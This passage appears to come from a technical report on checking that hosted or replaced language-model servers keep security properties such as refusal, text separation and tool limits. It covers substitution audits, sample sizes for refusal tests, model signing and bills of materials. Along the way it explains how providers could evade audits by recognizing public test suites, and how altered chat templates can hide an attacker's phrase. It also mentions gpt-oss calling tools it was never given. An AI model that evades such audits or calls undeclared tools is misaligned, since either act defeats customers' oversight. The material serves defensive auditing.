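A sensitive test will also flag honest hosts as running a different model, because hosts choose their own temperatures, penalties and system prompts. *AgentProv* (2026) reports that system prompts added by providers caused this error in text-based tests. It instead compares which tools a model chooses, and this method distinguished the two models in all 630 pairs it evaluated.

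*API-TAIL* (2026) measures how much power a test loses when it has to tolerate such choices. It adjusts Gao and colleagues' test and the rank-based test to accept a range of legitimate settings, then simulates a host that sends 10% of requests to a cheaper model. In the main comparison, which used answers of at most 30 tokens, neither test ever detected the substitution with 200 requests.

The researchers' own method scores each answer by how unlikely its tokens are under the model that the host claims to run. A token with a probability of 1% has a higher surprisal than one with 50%. For each answer, they add up the surprisal, subtract the amount expected from the model and divide by the standard deviation. They also adjust the assumed temperature until the average score for all the answers is close to zero, which absorbs changes that affect every answer. Then they count the answers that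 still score above 3, which would be about one in 740 under ideal conditions. The audit flags the host if there are more of these than any legitimate configuration is likely to produce.

With 200 requests, this method wrongly flagged honest hosts in at most 6.9% of simulated audits. It detected 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 cases. In the worst case, where the host used the previous version of the same model as served by its developer, it detected nothing, even with 400 requests.

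For a customer worried about security properties, the changes an audit tolerates matter more than its detection power. API-TAIL's list of legitimate settings includes an added system prompt and a repetition penalty of 1.1. That penalty is Ollama's former default, which made a reasoning model much worse at mathematics. The audit is designed to ignore such changes because a host that makes them still runs the advertised model. A pass suggests that the customer is getting the right weights, but the settings could still have weakened refusal.

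### How many prompts does a refusal test need?

An operator can check whether a property has survived by testing it directly, for example by sending harmful requests to the old and new servers and counting refusals. The number of requests determines how small a loss the test can detect. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) criticizes most audits of hosted models for fixing this number in advance, so that auditors can't tell how many requests they need for a given error rate.

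Suppose a model refused 95% of harmful requests on the old server and refuses 90% on the new one. The operator wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall, and a 5% risk of a false alarm if nothing has changed. The standard formula for two separate samples uses 1.96 for the false-alarm risk and 0.84 for the power:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.95 × 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.10) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 431

The operator therefore needs about 430 different prompts per server. Running JailbreakBench's 100 harmful requests four times with greedy decoding would add little information over running them once, because the answers would mostly be repeats.

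An operator can do better by sending the same prompts to both servers and looking only at those whose result changed. If the servers' underlying behavior is the same, a switch from refusal to compliance is as likely as the reverse. The probability that all changes go the same way is then 6.25% for five changes and 3.1% for six, which is below the usual 5% limit. If every change is from refusal to compliance, about 160 prompts give an 80% chance of seeing at least six. More prompts are needed if some changes go the other way.

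Rare changes take far more prompts to detect. Kadadekar found that batch size changed about 0.16% of refusal results. At that rate, the chance that n prompts all show no change is 0.9984 to the power n, so an operator needs about 1,870 prompts for a 95% chance of seeing even one change. With 100 prompts, the chance is only 15%.

Scoring errors can outnumber changes this rare. At Kadadekar's rates, an automatic scorer would report nine or ten changes in 1,870 prompts, but only about three would be real, so a person has to read the flagged answers. Generating the answers takes less work. At the 137 tokens per second that SGLang reached in one earlier test, 1,870 answers of 200 tokens would take about 45 minutes, even if generated one at a time.

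Tests of the other security properties usually need fewer trials, because violations tend to be repeatable. If a server turns a typed marker into a control token, it will normally do so every time. The difficulty is choosing an input that triggers the violation, and running more ordinary prompts doesn't help.

### Why "no significant difference" doesn't mean the servers are equivalent

Suppose the operator runs only 100 prompts on each server and counts 95 refusals on the old one and 90 on the new one. The difference isn't statistically significant, but the test hasn't ruled out a serious loss. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true differences reasonably compatible with the data, runs from a rise of about 2 percentage points to a fall of about 12. A smaller test would be even less likely to find a significant difference, so an operator who approves any swap without one would be more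 likely to approve a bad swap by testing less.

To demonstrate equivalence, the operator must first choose the largest acceptable difference and then collect enough data to rule out anything larger. If both servers truly refuse 95% of requests, the operator needs about 900 prompts on each to have an 80% chance of showing that their refusal rates differ by less than 3 points. That is twice as many as the operator needs to detect a fall of 5 points. Banterhearts' 468 prompts were too few for its 3-point margin.

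Kadadekar found that the average rates of change for different safety training methods were within 0.28 points of one another. With only 15 models, Kadadekar reports this as "no detectable association at the available power" and doesn't claim that the methods are equivalent.

### What a passing server can still hide

Testing with more prompts doesn't help against a hidden condition, such as the attacker's phrase in the altered templates of Fogel and colleagues. Comparing finished prompts has the same weakness, so the operator has to compare the template file itself with the original.

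A provider can also recognize a public suite. Moonshot AI has published 2,000 of the 4,000 requests in its tool-call test, along with the official service's responses. A dishonest provider could send those requests to a carefully configured server and all others to a cheaper one. Moonshot can check for this with the unpublished half, and customers can write their own prompts that resemble their ordinary traffic. OpenRouter's checks on live tool calls are harder to evade, because the provider would have to behave well on customers' actual requests. But OpenRouter can check those calls against a list of declared tools, and no such list exists for deciding whether a model should have refused a request.

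*One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites research that proposes hardware attestation because simple output comparisons are unreliable. In attestation, a processor signs a statement about the software it has loaded. A customer could use this statement to identify which version is running, but would still need to know whether that version has the property.

A pass also applies only to the versions and settings that the operator tested. DigitalOcean engineers wrote two repairs for Kimi K3's output separately and did not initially test them together. On some messages, one repair undid the other. The company also rewrites tool schemas so that vLLM will constrain the arguments, but it leaves a schema unchanged if it has more than ten levels of nesting or uses certain features. A test with a simple weather function could therefore pass while the operator's more complicated tools run without that constraint.

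Kadadekar therefore recommends testing the exact configuration that will serve users, including its batch settings, and pairing refusal prompts with ordinary questions. If refusals fall and accuracy on the ordinary questions falls too, the cause may be a general fault such as a wrong template. If only refusals change, the operator should look first for scoring errors and then for something specific to safety, such as a missing system prompt.

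The operator has to repeat the tests after each update. Baseten reran Moonshot's verifier at successive stages of its work on Kimi K3 to check that changes made for speed had not reduced accuracy. Few operators can use 240 GPU-hours to test every release, but they can compare finished text and token numbers at every update because that doesn't require running the model.

Customers of a hosted service may not know when the provider updates it. Gao and colleagues suggest comparing a service's new answers with its earlier ones. A customer who saves a few hundred answers on the day of a refusal test can later collect new ones and check for a change, without a copy of the weights. If the answers have changed, the old results may no longer apply, and the customer should run the refusal test again.

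## Could a specification state these properties?

A conformance test compares a server with a reference, which can itself be wrong, as DigitalOcean found with Moonshot's reference implementation. A written specification could settle such cases if it covered the property being tested.

Three kinds of document might help. A format specification defines how software writes a conversation for the model, such as which token number opens the system message. A behaviour specification states what the system must do, such as refuse at least 95% of a fixed list of harmful requests. A provenance record identifies who produced the files and how. A system can satisfy one of these and fail the others. For example, a correctly formatted prompt can still get a harmful answer, and a well-known publisher can release a broken template.

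### Harmony, a written format

On 5 August 2025, OpenAI (2025) published a guide to Harmony, the conversation format of its gpt-oss models. When instructions from Harmony's five roles conflict, the model is supposed to give them priority in this order: system, developer, user, assistant, tool. Tool results, which may come from a hostile web page, rank last. The application's own instructions, which other formats call the system prompt, go in the developer message.

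The model writes its reasoning in an analysis channel and its answer to the user in a final channel. OpenAI did not train the reasoning to the same safety standards as the final answer, and warns developers not to show it to users. Part of the system's safety therefore depends on the parser that separates the channels. If a new parser merged these two, users might read harmful text that the final answer leaves out.

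The guide also gives a number for each control token. For example, 200006 opens a message, 200007 closes it and 200012 marks the end of a tool call. A developer can check an implementation against these numbers exactly. But the list has no rule for user messages that contain a control token's characters, so two programs could both follow it and still differ in text separation.

OpenAI is more explicit about structured answers. It warns that describing the required fields in the prompt only influences the model, and that guaranteeing those fields requires constrained decoding.

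The format is complicated, so OpenAI recommends a Python and Rust library that converts messages into token IDs and parses the model's output.

### When the guide, the library and the template disagree

Within days of the release, users on Hugging Face compared gpt-oss-120b's packaged chat template with the guide and found several differences. The template treated any text before a tool call as reasoning, although the guide allows a note to the user there. It kept old reasoning that the software was apparently supposed to drop. It also left out a control token that introduces the data type of a tool call's arguments.

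A Hugging Face maintainer replied that the template generally followed the library's output, not the written specification, because much of the format was "in flux during development". The library left out the same control token by default. Dominik Kundel of OpenAI explained that the calling program has to specify it, because function calls tend to have this token and built-in tools don't.

In another case, the guide was wrong. A user complained that the template closed the model's earlier answers with a different token than the guide specified. Kundel confirmed that the library handled this correctly and promised to fix the guide, which now matches the library.

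Another fault was in the package's settings file, not in any of the three. The file did not list 200012 among the tokens at which the server should stop, so the model kept writing after calling a tool. The guide correctly describes 200012 as a stop token, but a server takes its stop tokens from the settings file.

OpenAI could settle these disputes because it had designed the format and its staff answered questions. An operator with only the guide, the library and the template could not have known which one to trust.

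### Reproducing OpenAI's scores

Most applications send messages in OpenAI's Chat Completions format, and the server converts them to Harmony. *In harmony with gpt-oss* (Mavrin, 2026) argues that this conversion loses information and helps explain why nobody had independently reproduced OpenAI's scores for gpt-oss-20b with tools. Mavrin wrote an agent that sends and receives Harmony tokens directly, and ran it on vLLM 0.14.1. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks.

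| Benchmark | OpenAI's score | Mavrin's score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, high reasoning effort | 60.7 | 60.4 | 56.2 to 64.8 |
| SWE-bench Verified, medium effort | 53.2 | 53.3 | 49.3 to 57.7 |
| AIME 2025 with tools, medium effort | 90.4 | 91.7 | 87.5 to 95.0 |

The scores match closely, but Mavrin changed both the format and the tools. His agent used the native format and offered the model the tools it had apparently used in training. Public logs of the larger gpt-oss-120b contained 860 calls to apply_patch, a file-editing tool that the agent in those logs had not defined. Mavrin attributed these calls to training, so he prompted gpt-oss-20b without any tools to see which ones it would try to call, and then supplied them. The study doesn't show how much of the improvement came from each change.

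*ReCUBE* (2026) ran gpt-oss-20b through mini-SWE-agent, the program that Mavrin adapted, but with standard chat templates. The model made about 25 format errors per task. The researchers blame the format, which fits Mavrin's account, although this agent also did not offer the model its familiar tools.

Mavrin also found that the position of the tool definitions mattered. When they were in the developer message, where the guide puts functions, the model did not call the tools reliably. When they were in the system message, it called the directory-listing tool in 98.6% of suitable prompts, compared with 29.4% when no tools were defined. The guide reserves the system message for built-in tools, but it names only a browser and a Python tool as common tools from training. An implementation could therefore follow the guide and still put these tools in the wrong place.

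The undeclared calls also matter for tool limits because the format does not prevent them. Mavrin's agent rejects calls to unknown tools and lets the model try again.

A format specification can also cover only the request interface. Open Responses' *Specification* defines a common one for many providers, based on OpenAI's Responses API. Like the request format that most servers already share, it makes a swap easier but doesn't show what has changed behind the interface.

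### How much behaviour has anyone specified?

The closest thing to a behaviour specification for gpt-oss is the set of pass marks that accompanies OpenAI's compatibility test. Kundel adds that a server whose benchmark results are "similar" to OpenAI's is probably correct, and suggests 16 attempts at each AIME problem, 8 at each GPQA question and one at each HealthBench question. The guidance includes no numerical threshold for similarity and no refusal rate.

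Kundel also points out that providers have not agreed on a name for the field in the request format that carries the model's earlier reasoning, which the model needs back after each tool call until it reaches a final answer. Some call it "reasoning" and others "reasoning_content". An application that looks for one name could lose the reasoning after moving to a server that uses the other, and the format does not require an error when this happens.

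### What a signature covers

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, has a specification for signing model packages. One signature can cover the weights, configuration files, tokenizers and datasets together (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*). The signing program hashes every file, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs it with a private key. The recipient recalculates the hashes and checks the signature with the matching public key. If somebody has changed even one word of a signed file, its hash will differ from the one in the manifest.

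In OpenSSF's July 2026 podcast episode *Signing the Future*, Mihai Maruseac explains that the signing software treats a model as a collection of files in a directory. A signature on the whole directory therefore protects a chat template stored there, and a signature on a GGUF file protects the template and vocabulary inside it.

The signature doesn't cover the server's defaults or the settings an operator gives the server at start-up, because these are outside the package. An operator could verify a package and then start vLLM with a different template, and the signature would still be valid.

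Some publishers already sign their models. NVIDIA has signed every model in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI). Kaggle's software signs models during upload, and IBM's *Signature verification* explains how to check signed Granite models. But in July 2026 Maruseac still listed Ollama and similar tools, which download a model when a user first runs it, among those without built-in verification.

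### Why a valid signature doesn't mean a safe model

A distributor who hides an instruction in a chat template can also sign the altered package. The signature will be valid because the files haven't changed since the distributor signed them. A signature protects users only if they know whose signature to expect and reject any other.

Even the right signature can cover a bad file. Google (2025) bases its guarantee on the assumption that nobody has compromised the training infrastructure. Maruseac mentions interns who sabotaged other interns' training by altering a checkpoint. If a company had signed the resulting model, every user's signature check would have passed despite the sabotage. Google notes that a public log of signatures still helps in such cases, because anyone can later search it for signatures on malicious files.

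CoSAI distinguishes claims about integrity (these are the files), provenance (this process made them from these inputs) and other properties, such as a benchmark score. A developer could publish a refusal rate as a property claim. The signature on the claim would show who made it and that nobody had altered it, but not that it was true. If a claim is false, CoSAI says users should trust whoever made it less in future, but they can do this only after somebody discovers that the claim is false.

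A true claim may also not apply to the user's system. In the Banterhearts comparison, even a signed statement of Llama 3.2 1B's refusal rate on Ollama would not have predicted its rate on vLLM.

Version 2 of the OpenSSF format is supposed to put many claims about a model in one file, including that one model is a compressed version of another. In July the group was considering a file with one signature per line. Maruseac acknowledged that somebody could delete a line and that some tools would not understand every claim. A claim could therefore be lost without anyone noticing.

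### Build records and bills of materials

Servers need provenance as much as models do. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a specification for showing how software was built. A build record under version 1.2 could show that a copy of vLLM came from the expected source code and build system, and would expose a copy that an attacker had built from other code.

SLSA would not reveal that a new release had changed the repetition penalty, because the developers intended that change. It also excludes code quality, deliberately malicious producers and unsafe use, such as leaving default passwords in place. A SLSA rating doesn't extend to a program's dependencies either, so a good rating for Ollama would not cover the llama.cpp code inside it.

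A bill of materials lists what a product contains. The two main formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, both have fields for AI models. Version 1.7 of CycloneDX became an international standard in December 2025 (Ecma International, *Standard ECMA-424*, 2025).

CycloneDX's *AI Models and Model Cards* describes fields for a model's ancestors, task, architecture, datasets, inputs, outputs, test results and limitations. None of these fields is for a chat template, a tokenizer or server settings. An operator could still include them, because CycloneDX also lets a bill of materials describe source code and configurations as separate components. Two honest suppliers could therefore describe the same system differently, with only one listing its chat template.

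SPDX's *hyperparameter* field is for settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate, so it doesn't cover the temperature or the repetition penalty. SPDX's build profile can record parameters and environment variables, but only those in force when somebody built the software. Neither describes how an operator runs the software.

Upcoming versions of SPDX and CycloneDX may be able to state these properties. The first release candidate of SPDX 3.1 appeared in January 2026, and *What's new in SPDX 3.1* (Bennet, 2026) lists an updated AI profile and new profiles for services and operations. Server settings might fit in one of these. CycloneDX has announced that version 2.0 will include threat models, risks and the controls that address them, so a supplier could in principle list a template sandbox as a control.

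Governments have also issued a voluntary list of minimum contents for AI bills of materials, described in Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026). A separate list for all software followed in July, and the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) notes that AI systems may need more than that list contains.

### What to report about a server

Pape and colleagues recommend a different kind of record, a description of the running system to accompany any published result. Its contents should depend on how much the researcher controls.

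| Set-up | What to report |
|---|---|
| Self-hosted server | The server and its version, the exact model files and precision, the hardware, the sampling settings, how the software applied the chat template, and the optimizations in use |
| Managed service | The provider, the exact model name, the date, all request settings, and any model revision or system fingerprint |
| Router | The router and its version, its rules for choosing a provider, the provider and model behind each request, and any retries or fallbacks |

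For self-hosted servers, they also suggest publishing a container or a list of exact software versions so that others can rebuild the system. Few researchers provide all of this now. Of the 5,638 code repositories that Pape and colleagues could inspect, 1,778 had no description of the software environment.

The list covers several parts that security depends on, but its purpose is to make benchmarks reproducible. Reporting that prefix caching was on would satisfy it, even without specifying whether users shared the cache.

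A system fingerprint is an identifier that a provider returns with each answer and changes whenever the system behind it changes. Pape and colleagues ask providers to add one, because fixing the random seed doesn't help if the provider has replaced the server. A customer who saved the fingerprint when running a refusal test would know to repeat the test when the fingerprint changed. But the customer would not learn what had changed in the system, and would have to trust the provider to update the fingerprint honestly.

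*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) goes further and proposes signing every answer, so that a customer could trace it to a particular model version and deployment. The document is a single-author draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, with an expiry date of 2 October 2026.

### Where each property is written down

The table gives the closest public document and the closest test or record for each security property, with the main gap that remains.

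| Property | Where it is written down | Test or record | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Nowhere as a required rate | JailbreakBench and AdvBench supply harmful requests. | No pass mark for a server |
| Text separation | Mistral AI's documentation, for its own tokenizer | *Same Bytes, Different Authority* tested 400 tokenizers. | No common rule for typed markers |
| Tool limits | OpenAI's definition of strict tools, and vLLM's manual | Moonshot AI's schema accuracy and OpenRouter's live checks | Defaults differ between servers |
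| Containment | Jinja's manual, for its sandbox | Vulnerability records, such as CERT/CC's note on SGLang | A record appears only after somebody finds a flaw |
| Request isolation | vLLM's security guide | Timing measurements on vLLM | No common test across servers |
| Package integrity | The OpenSSF specification | A signature that follows it | Many download tools don't check signatures |

Most of these documents describe a single product. When an operator replaces vLLM, vLLM's security guide no longer applies, and the new server's developers never agreed to follow it. Package integrity is the exception, because any publisher can adopt its specification and any user can check the resulting record. It is also the only one of these properties that concerns just the files, not what the system does with them.

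### Objections and replies

One objection is that models change too fast for anyone to write a stable specification. Harmony's template, library and guide disagreed within a week of release. The signing project had a similar problem in April 2025, when its first version settled on one of several trial formats and caused trouble for early adopters who had chosen another. Maruseac's reply is to make later versions compatible in both directions. The group also separated the specification from its Python program, so that developers using Go, Rust or C++ can run the same conformance tests. This helps only where someone still maintains the software, and Pape and colleagues found that 22% of the programs and services they counted had been inactive for six months.

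Legitimate customisation is a harder problem, because operators have good reasons to edit templates and every compressed copy differs from the original file. CoSAI says that whoever changes a model should add a new signature, so that users can trace the chain back to the original developer. In the current format, a model changed by many parties could need tens of signature files, so version 2 is supposed to combine them. But even a complete chain only identifies who made each change, and someone still has to read the template to find out whether the change was harmless. A rule against all changes would be no better, because it would also block useful ones. Mavrin, for example, got good results by putting tools where OpenAI's guide doesn't put ordinary functions.

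Determinism also has a drawback, because busy services need the optimizations that cause numerical differences. Pape and colleagues recommend a deterministic mode only for testing, and say that an operator who wanted to remove every difference might have to abandon a server entirely. But this matters little for most of the properties in the table. The order in which a GPU adds numbers doesn't affect whether a typed marker becomes a control token, whether a template runs in a sandbox or whether a signature matches.

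Refusal does depend on it, at least slightly, and the last objection, that a model's behaviour varies too much to specify exactly, applies most strongly to refusal. OpenAI in effect answers this objection by specifying success rates rather than answers. Mavrin's results show that an outsider can meet a published rate on different software, but also that such a specification would be loose. Even with 500 tasks, the confidence interval extended more than four points either side of the score, so a test of refusal rates with that precision could miss a small drop.
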